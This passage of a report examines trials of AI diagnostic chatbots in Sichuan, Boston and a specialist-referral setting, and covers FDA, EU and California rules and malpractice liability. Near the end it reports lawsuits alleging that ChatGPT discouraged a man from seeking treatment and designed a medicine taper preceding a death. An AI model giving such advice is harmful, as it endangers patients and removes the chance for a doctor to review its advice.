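Doctors' decisions moved in the same direction as the chatbot's advice. The table compares patients who received the link with patients who did not, and both groups saw the same doctors.

| What happened | Average across both groups | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −27 points |
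| Traditional Chinese medicine prescribed | 18% | −2.2 points | −13 points |
| Antibiotics prescribed | 13% | −1.5 points | −9 points |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16 points |

Spending on medicines fell slightly, while total spending per visit, about 206 yuan, did not change significantly.

The last column follows from how few people used the chatbot. If the link changed nothing for patients who ignored it, the 17.1% who used it must account for the whole effect, so the fall in prescriptions among users was about

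4.6 ÷ 0.171 ≈ 27 points.

That effect is very large for what was usually a single reply. It also applies only to patients who accept such an offer, so it doesn't predict what would happen if everyone used a chatbot.

Patients had to bring the chatbot's advice to the doctor themselves. In a survey after the visit, 80.6% of users who responded said they had told their doctor about it, compared with only 12% of people in the Polish survey who had used AI before a visit. Patients may feel freer to mention a chatbot that the hospital offered, but people who answer surveys may also be more talkative.

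A patient who has read the chatbot's reply might ask for a blood test or question whether an antibiotic is necessary. Chen and colleagues worked from chat logs, medical records and surveys, so they had to infer what happened in the consulting room. If patients' questions and requests changed doctors' decisions, the effect should be larger among doctors who listen to their patients. The researchers therefore asked doctors about their attitudes and compared the results.

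| Doctor's view | Change in prescriptions | Change in visits with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Finds patients' outside medical knowledge "very helpful" | −10.4 points | +9.4 points |
| Finds it less helpful | −3.5 points | +0.7 points (could be chance) |
| Strongly agrees that patients should closely follow doctors' recommendations | −3.2 points | +1.5 points |
| Agrees less strongly | −6.8 points | +4.6 points |

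The increase in testing came almost entirely from doctors who valued what patients had learned elsewhere. Patients usually can't get a hospital test unless a doctor orders it, so they are unlikely to get one if the doctor dismisses their request. Prescriptions fell less among the less receptive doctors, but they still fell, possibly because patients can refuse a drug even if the doctor has no interest in their opinion.

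Doctors might also have ordered the extra tests to protect themselves from complaints by better-informed patients. Chen and colleagues consider this less likely because the increase was concentrated among receptive doctors, but they can't rule it out. They asked doctors about their attitudes only after the experiment, so a month of seeing these patients could have influenced some answers.

The chatbot had more effect on doctors who already prescribed a lot. Prescriptions of traditional Chinese medicine fell by about 2.8 points among doctors who had prescribed it more often than was typical for their department, compared with 0.5 points among the others. The pattern for antibiotics was similar.

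Doctors did not change how they treated patients without the link, and the differences between the two sets of doctors disappeared when the experiment ended. This is not surprising, because the 117 doctors had 998 chatbot visits between them and so averaged fewer than nine each in a month. A doctor might well change their habits if half of their patients arrived with chatbot advice, but we can't tell from this experiment.

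The effect on patients may have lasted longer. Between October and December 2025, visits by patients who had received the link were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, though the difference was only borderline significant. The difference in prescriptions had disappeared. The link expired after the original visit, but some patients may have started using other chatbots.

#### Whether the patients were better off

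The records showed no sign of short-term harm. Patients with the link were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, from an average of 16%, but this difference was also of borderline significance and was not significant in a stricter analysis. Return visits are a crude measure of health, because patients may stay away after recovering, losing confidence in the hospital or going to another one.

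Patients with the link were slightly less positive about the visit. In the survey, 84.5% of them said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of patients without the link. After adjustment for differences among patients and among doctors, the gap was 4.1 percentage points. Of those with the link, 83.3% were very satisfied, compared with about 86% of those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 13% of patients responded, and those with the link responded less often, so the survey results are less reliable than the records. According to the records, the two groups bought their prescribed drugs and completed their tests about equally often.

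Doctors' impressions of communication differed from patients'. Doctors who saw some patients with the link were more likely than other doctors to say that their patients described symptoms very clearly and were easy to talk to, but they found their patients less willing to follow advice. Only 171 doctors responded, so the estimates of these differences are imprecise. Patients may have given lower ratings because the chatbot had led them to expect longer explanations than a doctor can give in nine minutes.

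Chen and colleagues do not say whether care improved overall. If the hospital offered the link before 1,000 visits, about 46 fewer would end with a prescription and 27 more would include a test. Doctors in China often prescribe antibiotics and traditional medicine unnecessarily, so many of the avoided prescriptions may not have been needed. But some of those patients may have needed the drug, and the records don't show which. The extra tests could find illnesses that doctors would have missed, or cost money and find nothing. The lower willingness to follow advice could also be good or bad, depending on the advice.

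### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's chatbot AMIE gave patients a list of possible diagnoses and sent the same list to their doctors. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the publication of the results on 8 October. Most of the details below come from a March preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026).

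The study ran from April to November 2025 at a large primary care practice belonging to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Patients with an urgent but non-emergency appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about their symptoms and history, summarised their answers and asked for corrections. It then presented possible diagnoses as matters to discuss with the doctor, unlike g-AMIE, which does not show patients its diagnoses. The doctor received a summary and the transcript, which included the possible diagnoses. AMIE also drafted a plan for tests and treatment, but neither the patient nor the doctor saw it.

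The patients were a selected group. Clinic staff had already judged that they didn't need emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Participants also needed a computer, because the supervision system didn't work on phones, and they tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent patients. Of the 114 people who enrolled, 98 completed both the chat and the appointment, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

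#### A doctor watching every chat

A supervising doctor watched each conversation live through a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The doctor had to stop the chat if someone was at immediate risk of harm, the AI was seriously upsetting the patient, the conversation could lead to medical harm, or the patient asked to stop. After the chat, the doctor spoke with the patient and corrected any errors.

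Supervisors never stopped a chat, but according to Live Well News, the Lancet version reports that they corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement. The preprint reported only three corrections or additions. In one, the supervisor asked about further symptoms to rule out an emergency. In another, the supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE's claim that an operation the patient had already had was still to come.

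One hundred people finished the chat, including two who then missed their appointments. None of the chats were stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%, by the same rule that applied to Utah's prescription renewals. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have affected what they wrote. Nobody in the study needed an emergency department, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE recognises emergencies among real patients.

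The supervision also makes it harder to predict how AMIE would perform without it. By the time patients saw their own doctor, another doctor had already read the conversation and dealt with its errors. Few clinics could afford to have a doctor watch every chat.

#### How often the list was right

Eight weeks after each visit, three doctors read the patient's records and decided on the final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's answers. Two doctors then checked whether AMIE's list included that diagnosis or one very close to it.

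| Position of the final diagnosis in AMIE's list | Patients (of 98) |
|---|---|
| First | 55 (56%) |
| In the first three | 73 (about 75%) |
| Anywhere in the list, which had up to seven entries | 88 (90%) |

*Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the 90% figure also appears in the peer-reviewed version. The right diagnosis was somewhere on the full list much more often than it was the first entry, but the full list also gave the doctor more wrong diagnoses to rule out.

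These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy, because the doctors who treated the patients had access to its list. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it often depended on the treating doctor's judgement. For example, AMIE might list bronchitis first for a patient with mild pneumonia. If the doctor then switched from pneumonia to bronchitis and the patient recovered without an X-ray, the recorded diagnosis would be bronchitis, and AMIE's wrong answer would be counted as correct.

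AMIE's accuracy stayed high in the 46 cases where a test had confirmed the diagnosis, though somewhat lower than in the other cases. This suggests that the problem doesn't explain most of AMIE's score. But even in those 46 cases, the list might have influenced which tests the doctor ordered.

Brodeur and colleagues also examined AMIE's internal reasoning during the conversations. AMIE's confidence rose as it gathered more information, whether or not its list of possible diagnoses turned out to be right. They conclude that showing doctors this reasoning probably wouldn't improve their diagnoses.

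Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the treating doctors without knowing which were which. They rated the diagnoses about equally good, and their ratings of the plans' safety and appropriateness did not differ significantly. But they rated the treating doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money.

The treating doctors could examine the patient, read the medical record and consult AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the doctors would have done without AMIE, or how well AMIE would have done with the information the doctors had. The researchers also shortened AMIE's longer lists so that length wouldn't reveal which lists were AMIE's.

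#### What the doctors did with it

Doctors returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. In 16 of them, the doctor reported not having had a chance to read the transcript or summary, which research staff had to email separately from the medical record. Doctors had therefore read at least one of the two documents in at least 44 of the 98 visits (45%), and in up to 82 (84%) if all those who didn't return a survey had also done so.

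Doctors who had read the material completed 44 surveys. In 33 of these (75%), they called the material helpful for preparing. In 57%, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did during the visit. In 18%, they thought it hadn't, and in the rest they were undecided or didn't answer. In only one survey did the doctor call the preparation somewhat harmful.

The 57% figure shows that the transcript mattered to doctors, but not that it improved their decisions. Doctors could report a change whether the transcript led them to ask an extra question or abandon a correct diagnosis. They may also be unaware of some of its influence. For example, a doctor who never thinks of a condition because AMIE left it out would have no reason to report a change.

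In interviews, the ten doctors who saw the most participants said they spent less of the visit collecting information and more of it checking what AMIE had collected. They also said that these patients arrived with a clearer account of their problem than patients who search online, who bring scattered information that doesn't fit their case. Several of the supervisors were also interviewed, and their concerns included anchoring, overreliance on AMIE, and the risk that it would reinforce health anxiety.

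The study's main limitation is that it had no comparison group. Every patient used AMIE, so nobody knows how many of these diagnoses the doctors would have got right without it. Some of the 57% who changed what they did may have corrected a mistake or made one. The study can show that the arrangement is workable under close supervision, which was its main purpose, but not that it makes care safer.

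The same limitation applies to the Google headline about better relationships between patients and doctors. AMIE's users were mostly positive about it, but they had volunteered to try a chatbot. In the Sichuan study, which had a comparison group, patients with access to a chatbot rated communication with their doctor slightly lower than the comparison group did. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the AMIE study, and many of the researchers work for Google.

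### PreA before a specialist visit

The PreA chatbot, which ran on a small version of GPT-4, was meant to do part of the work a family doctor does before referring a patient. It asked patients about their symptoms, then wrote a report for the specialist with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Its developers designed it with patients, health workers and hospital managers in an area where many people see specialists without a referral.

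*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes the randomized trial, which covered 111 specialists in 24 fields. The researchers randomly assigned patients, or the relatives caring for them, to use PreA alone (691 participants analyzed), use it with help from staff (689) or not use it (689). Staff help made no significant difference to the main results, so the table compares patients who used PreA alone with those who didn't use it.

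| | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Average consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Average time the doctor spent reading the report | About 15 seconds | About 4 seconds |
| Patients' rating of ease of communication (out of 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Patients' satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.99 | 3.41 |
| Doctors' rating of how well the report helped coordinate care (out of 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |

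Consultations were 76 seconds (about 29%) shorter with PreA. Doctors spent 11 more seconds reading, so they saved a little over a minute per patient. Patients spent about three and a half minutes chatting with PreA, but they might otherwise have spent much of that time waiting.

The trial's doctors saw an average of 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues who weren't taking part. The researchers hadn't randomly chosen which doctors took part, so those who did may already have been faster. The doctors also rated the PreA reports higher, which is unsurprising because the reports for other patients contained only age and sex.

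A shorter visit is useful only if the doctor leaves out steps that are no longer needed. A specialist who already knows that the pain began three weeks ago doesn't need to ask again. But the visit could also be shorter because the doctor asked fewer questions of their own or skipped part of the examination, and consultation time alone can't show the reason.

#### Did the doctors copy the AI?

The researchers worried that specialists with so little time would adopt PreA's conclusions without thinking the case through. They trained a program to detect from doctors' notes whether PreA had been used, but it did no better than chance, scoring 0.57 on a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect. The notes from visits with and without PreA also didn't differ significantly in their histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

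This is good evidence against large-scale copying, but weaker evidence against individual mistakes. Suppose, hypothetically, that PreA's report changed the diagnosis in 5% of the 691 cases, or about 35, half for the better and half for the worse. Those changes would be spread over 24 medical fields and many diseases, so a program looking for general differences between two sets of notes could easily miss them. It would also miss errors of omission, because it can't detect a condition that is absent from both the report and the notes.

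The doctors' opinions make the result harder to interpret. At the end of their shifts, 72 of the 111 doctors said PreA was useful for their clinical decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its diagnostic suggestions as one of its most valuable features. Yet PreA had no detectable effect on the diagnoses in their notes. The suggestions may have helped doctors reach the same conclusions faster, or reassured them about those they had already reached. Some doctors may also have been polite about a tool their hospital was testing.

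In a separate analysis, reviewers compared the reports with the doctors' notes in 576 cases. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases and clearly disagreed in fewer than 6%. In the rest, the doctor hadn't recorded a diagnosis. When doctors recorded one, it agreed with the report more than nine times out of ten. The reviewers counted agreement whenever the doctor's diagnosis was among the possibilities PreA listed, which makes agreement easier to reach.

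High agreement between PreA and doctors could mean that PreA was usually right, that doctors followed it, or that both made the same mistakes. The trial in Madrid could partly separate these explanations because the AI also ran in the consultations of doctors who could not see its output. In the PreA trial, however, patients in the comparison group had no conversation with PreA, so there were no reports to compare with their doctors' notes.

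### Why the results differ and what nobody counted

The table compares the main results. For the Sichuan experiment, it gives the effect of offering the chatbot, including to people who ignored it.

| | Sichuan experiment | AMIE study | PreA trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the doctor learned the AI's answer | From the patient | Transcript and summary | Report |
| Comparison group | Yes, randomized | No | Yes, randomized |
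| Tests and treatment | Fewer prescriptions, more tests | No comparison without AI | No significant difference in notes |
| Patients' satisfaction with the visit | Slightly lower (could be chance) | No comparison without AI | Higher |
| Diagnostic errors caught or caused | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

The two randomized studies had conflicting results on both treatment and satisfaction. The PreA trial was much smaller, but all the patients assigned to PreA were meant to use it, so its effect wasn't diluted as it was in Sichuan. If PreA had reduced prescriptions by anywhere near the 27 points estimated for users in Sichuan, the researchers would probably have noticed.

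The more likely reason is that the tools did different jobs. PreA gave the doctor a history and saved time, while the Sichuan chatbot gave patients opinions about drugs and tests that they could compare with the doctor's. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction when discussing the higher satisfaction in the PreA trial. The hospitals and patients also differed, so the tools' design may not explain everything.

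None of the studies counted rescues or harmful switches. The Sichuan researchers knew what doctors prescribed but not whether the diagnosis was right. The Boston researchers had a final diagnosis for every patient but no record of what the doctor thought before reading AMIE's list. The PreA researchers compared the doctors' notes with one another and with the AI's reports, but neither comparison shows what illness the patient had.

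To count these errors, researchers could choose at random which patients' AI-generated diagnoses doctors see, then have an independent panel determine the correct diagnosis for every patient from later tests and follow-up. The panel would need to investigate both groups equally thoroughly, because a group that had more tests would appear to have more disease.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose doctors are wrong about 10% of patients without the AI's answer and 8% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 3,200 patients in each group. If they offered patients a chatbot and only 17% used it, the expected difference would shrink from 2 percentage points to about a third of a point, and they would need about 120,000 patients in each group.

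## What the law expects of the doctor, the patient and the developer

Lawmakers already treat a doctor's review as a safeguard, although no trial has yet counted the diagnostic errors that doctors catch or make after seeing a patient's AI-generated diagnosis. In the United States, some diagnostic software is not regulated as a medical device because a professional can check the basis of its advice. The European Union plans to require makers of high-risk AI to build it so that people can oversee it. Malpractice law also puts pressure on doctors, since a patient who comes to harm can sue the doctor who reviewed the diagnosis.

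### When diagnostic software is a medical device

In American law, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. Software intended to diagnose disease is a device, even if it's only an app. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, judges that intention from labels, advertising and the company's statements. In its policy on device software, the FDA gives the example of an app that switches on a phone's light. The app isn't a device if the company sells it for general use, but it may become one if the company promotes it to doctors for examining patients.

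OpenAI's statement in January that it did not intend ChatGPT Health for diagnosis therefore has legal weight, but it is not conclusive. A federal regulation allows other evidence of intent, such as a company's knowledge that people use its product for a purpose it doesn't advertise, and many people use chatbots to investigate symptoms.

In 2016, Congress took some software out of the device rules through the 21st Century Cures Act, the law that also requires the instant release of test results. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency revised twice in January, explains how it reads the exemption. Software has to meet four conditions:

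- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information such as symptoms, single test results and treatment guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The table shows where some common kinds of software fall.

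| Software | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Gives a doctor possible diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and lab results | No device requirements, if the doctor can review the basis |
| Gives a doctor possible diagnoses based on an image | Device |
| Alerts a doctor to a possible stroke or sepsis | Device |
| Estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease for a doctor | No device requirements, if the doctor can review the basis |
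| Estimates the risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Gives a patient recommendations about diagnosis or treatment | Device, but the FDA leaves some low-risk kinds alone |
| Encourages healthy habits, with no link to disease | Not a device |

Some entries have no device requirements because the FDA has decided not to enforce the law, not because the software is exempt. For example, software that names a single diagnosis does more than offer options, but the FDA doesn't intend to act if the other possibilities are highly improbable and the software meets the remaining conditions.

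The distinction between long-term and 24-hour forecasts depends largely on how much time the doctor has, because a doctor in a hurry can't examine the basis of a recommendation. But even a doctor with plenty of time can't tell whether a ten-year risk figure is right.

### What counts as independent review

The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by telling doctors which patients the software is for, what information it needs, and how it was developed and tested. The output should also point out gaps in the patient's data. For example, a doctor who learns that the software had no record of the patient's medicines knows to ask about them.

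Accuracy alone does not qualify software for the exemption. The FDA gives the example of software that suggests next steps after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It is still a device because the doctor can't see which details from the patient's record it used or which of them led to the recommendation.

However, the legal test is whether the maker intends to make review possible, not whether doctors carry it out. A company could provide a clear account of its data and methods that few doctors ever open. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing, but it does not ask for evidence that doctors catch the software's mistakes. In the experiments described earlier, doctors sent out most of the faulty drafts they reviewed, and radiologists followed wrong explanations about as often as correct ones.

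The FDA warns in its guidance that urgency makes automation bias more likely, which is one reason it keeps time-critical software under the device rules. This addresses only part of the problem, because the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case and the planted errors still lowered their scores.

Tighter conditions would have drawbacks too. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it added conditions Congress had not written and discouraged useful tools. Requiring a trial before any doctor sees a list of possible diagnoses would also delay the lists that prevent errors.

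### Where this leaves tools for patients

The exemption covers only advice to professionals. The FDA treats software that gives such recommendations to patients or their caregivers as a device. If a clinic's chatbot sends the same list of diagnoses to patient and doctor, the exemption might cover the doctor's copy but would not cover the patient's. A tool that shows its diagnosis only to the doctor, as g-AMIE does, seems more likely to qualify, though the FDA would still look at everything else it does.

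The FDA doesn't act on all software that qualifies as a device. According to *Step 7* of the FDA's online guide for developers, the agency generally doesn't act on software that helps patients manage their own condition without suggesting specific treatments. It takes the same approach to some software that turns a checklist of common symptoms into a list of possible conditions. An LLM can go well beyond a checklist by asking follow-up questions, interpreting lab results and recommending a drug in one conversation.

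The wellness rules don't remove the difficulty. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) says that software for maintaining a healthy lifestyle is not a device if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. A table in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* adds that the FDA also declines to enforce its rules for low-risk software that links healthy habits to a lower risk of some chronic diseases. A chatbot can plan someone's running schedule under these rules, but if the same person then types that their chest hurts on hills, an answer naming angina is no longer about wellness.

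A professional tool has to include an explanation of its output to stay outside the device rules, while a general chatbot may stay outside them because its maker says it isn't for diagnosis. When a patient forwards the chatbot's answer, the doctor may receive none of the information that the FDA wants a professional tool to provide. The doctor can ask for the whole conversation to see what the patient typed, but it won't show how often the chatbot is wrong about similar patients.

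The FDA is considering whether LLMs need a different regulatory approach. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises. Under the paper's approach, risk would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The FDA asks whether software for patients is riskier because patients are less able to tell whether an answer is reliable. It also raises the possibility of a chatbot starting with general information and becoming more directive as the conversation goes on.

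Options for evaluating an AI include testing it somewhat as licensing bodies test clinicians, running it in a live clinic without letting it affect care, and having clinicians review samples of its output after release. Hiding the AI's answers from doctors during the live run would give a hospital separate answers from each, which it needs to measure how their errors overlap.

None of this is binding yet. The FDA stresses on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is not even draft guidance. The comment period closed on 19 October. In *GenAI*, RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, counts more than 500 comments.

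### Europe's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

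Most diagnostic software will probably count as high-risk, because the Act's high-risk category includes medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. EU device law generally requires that assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

The Act's original timetable applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 August 2028. Under either timetable, makers of medical devices do not yet have to comply with Article 14. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of its high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly. Existing device law continues to apply in the meantime.

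The authority to override helps a doctor who has noticed a mistake. Knowing about automation bias is a weaker protection, since the doctors in Pakistan made mistakes despite their training. A regulator could instead ask how many planted errors a hospital's reviewers catch, but Article 14 doesn't set a target for this.

The article also fits hospital software much better than a patient's screenshot, because a hospital can choose who oversees a system it has bought. A family doctor who is handed a ChatGPT answer did not choose the system, can't see its settings and has had no training from its maker.

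### California's rule against imitation doctors

California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, bars developers and operators of AI from using titles, letters or phrases that falsely suggest the AI has a healthcare licence. They also may not advertise or design the AI in a way that implies a licensed person is providing its advice or assessment. The state's professional licensing boards can enforce the law.

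An app that called its chatbot "Dr. Lee" and gave it a white coat would risk breaking AB 489. A chatbot that presents itself plainly as software may still tell someone they probably have shingles, and the law doesn't require the diagnosis to be right. The law may keep some patients from mistaking an AI's answer for one a doctor has checked. When a doctor does sign off on an AI's message, the patient also needs to know whether the doctor has checked all of it, because the doctor may have approved it after reading only part.

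### What a doctor risks

A patient who sues for malpractice in the United States generally has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, acted less carefully than a reasonable doctor would have, and harmed them as a result. Either side can use an AI-generated diagnosis as evidence, but it does not replace any part of this test.

If the man with the swollen calf shows the doctor a chatbot's warning about a clot, goes home without a scan and then has a pulmonary embolism, his lawyer can show a jury the warning. If the chatbot instead suggested a muscle strain and the doctor agreed, the doctor can't simply blame the chatbot, because the jury will want to know why nobody investigated a warm, swollen leg after a long flight.

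*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, asked 1,334 American adults to imagine being jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants learned that the radiologist had used no AI, that an AI had also missed the problem, or that an AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

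| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |

Participants were clearly harsher on a radiologist who overruled a correct AI. Agreeing with a wrong AI gave the radiologist little protection compared with using no AI, and those differences could be due to chance. In the brain-bleed case, participants were more forgiving of a radiologist who overruled the AI when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

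In an earlier experiment on treatment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer described a doctor choosing a drug dose for a cancer patient, who then came to harm. About 2,000 adults judged the doctor. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, doctors who followed it were judged less harshly than those who didn't. When it had recommended an unusual dose, doctors gained no similar benefit from rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

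Participants in both experiments read short descriptions online, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Many malpractice claims never reach a jury. The AI in the experiments was a professional tool, and jurors might give less weight to a chatbot that a patient consulted at home, especially if the patient had left out many symptoms.

Even so, the results give doctors a reason to order tests they think are unnecessary. In the earlier example, patients who asked a chatbot "Could this be a clot?" often got a yes, but only 9 of the 142 who got that answer had one. A doctor who ordered scans for all 142 would find no clot in 133 of them. But a jury would hear only about one of the 9 patients for whom the chatbot was right. A short note of what the chatbot suggested, what the doctor found and why the doctor disagreed would help a jury see the decision as it looked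 at the time.

#### Does an unsolicited result have to be read?

No American court seems to have settled whether a doctor must read an AI-generated diagnosis that a patient sends without being asked. Courts would probably apply the ordinary test of what a reasonable doctor would have done in the circumstances. A stranger who emails a doctor a chatbot conversation will usually have a weak claim, because the doctor has not taken them on as a patient.

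The case for a duty is stronger if the sender is already a patient, and stronger still if the clinic asked for the information. A clinic that texts its patients a link to a chatbot and puts the result in their file would struggle to argue that nobody needed to look at it. In the AMIE study, doctors didn't always get to read such results. If that happened at a clinic using a similar tool without a supervisor watching each chat, nobody would be there to notice an urgent warning.

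There are good arguments against a general duty. Reading long conversations takes time away from other patients. A rule that punished doctors for everything in a long attachment would also encourage clinics to refuse attachments. But if doctors were liable only for what they had opened, their safest choice would be to open nothing.

A reasonable compromise is for the clinic to tell patients in advance what it reads and when, and to direct urgent problems elsewhere. For example, an automatic reply could say that the doctor will read chatbot conversations during the appointment, and that anyone with chest pain should call an ambulance. This reply would not excuse a doctor who had seen a warning in a chatbot conversation and ignored it.

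In most American states, a court can reduce a patient's compensation if the patient's own carelessness contributed to the harm. A doctor might argue that a patient who hid a chatbot's advice to stop a medicine made the problem harder to find, but that argument is weaker if nobody asked the patient about using AI.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare provider groups have asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. This seems right for flaws that show up only across thousands of patients, since no single doctor could detect them. It is less convincing when the doctor could have caught the mistake by examining the patient.

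### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Several plaintiffs are now asking courts to hold the developer responsible. Scott Winters, the Florida man who had a pulmonary embolism, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026), Winters argues that the chatbot went beyond giving information and practised medicine without a licence. OpenAI says it does not intend ChatGPT to replace medical professionals.

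The parents of the woman with epilepsy make a similar argument in their October suit. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In a third case, reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026), the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising on mental health treatment.

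State attorneys general have taken a different approach. Iowa is suing OpenAI under the state's consumer fraud law, according to Opsahl (2026) in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*. Iowa accuses OpenAI of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, particularly for minors, amid reports that ChatGPT has given false medical advice. Seven other states took similar action at the same time, and Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, also lists dangerous medical advice among the accusations. OpenAI responded that it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026).

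No court appears to have ruled on whether these allegations are true. The individual plaintiffs will have to show that ChatGPT's advice caused the harm, which may be difficult if other things also influenced the decision to stay at home or stop a medicine. The states' claims depend more on what OpenAI told the public and how it warned users.

A doctor who saw the tapering schedule beforehand could have stopped it. But if ChatGPT persuaded Winters that he didn't need treatment, as he alleges, it also removed the chance for a doctor to review its advice.

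### Whether "ask your doctor" protects anyone

Chatbot companies commonly tell users to consult a doctor. These notices remind people that the software can't examine them, and a patient who takes the advice gives a doctor the chance to correct a mistake. The companies can fairly argue that they can't know the circumstances of each of a chatbot's hundreds of millions of users, and that forbidding it to discuss symptoms would leave many people to use a search engine instead.

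Critics answer that a notice costs the company almost nothing and leaves the patient with the harder task of seeing a doctor. Some people turn to AI because they can't afford a doctor, so they can't follow advice to see one. The notice can also help the company in court even when the rest of the answer reads like a diagnosis. Fear of lawsuits may also distort the medical advice. The researchers in Sichuan suspected this when chatbots were cautious about drugs but not about tests.

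A general notice also faces a problem of numbers. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 people asked a chatbot about chest pain. It wrongly reassured 10 who needed urgent care and correctly reassured 850 who didn't. Suppose a notice persuades an extra fifth of each group to see a doctor. Doctors then see 2 more of the people in danger and 170 more of the others, or

170 ÷ 2 = 85 extra visits without an urgent problem for each extra patient in danger.

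If nobody heeds the notice, it prevents no harm and leads to no extra visits. A more specific instruction, such as "call an ambulance if the pain spreads to your arm or you start to sweat", could lead more of the people at risk to seek care, and fewer of those who aren't. Patients can also check for these symptoms without having to decide how far to trust the chatbot.

A general notice alone therefore seems to shift responsibility more than it protects patients. A company that relies on doctors to catch its chatbot's errors could at least make that easier by offering a one-page summary for the doctor with the patient's own words, the conditions the chatbot considered and the questions it never asked.
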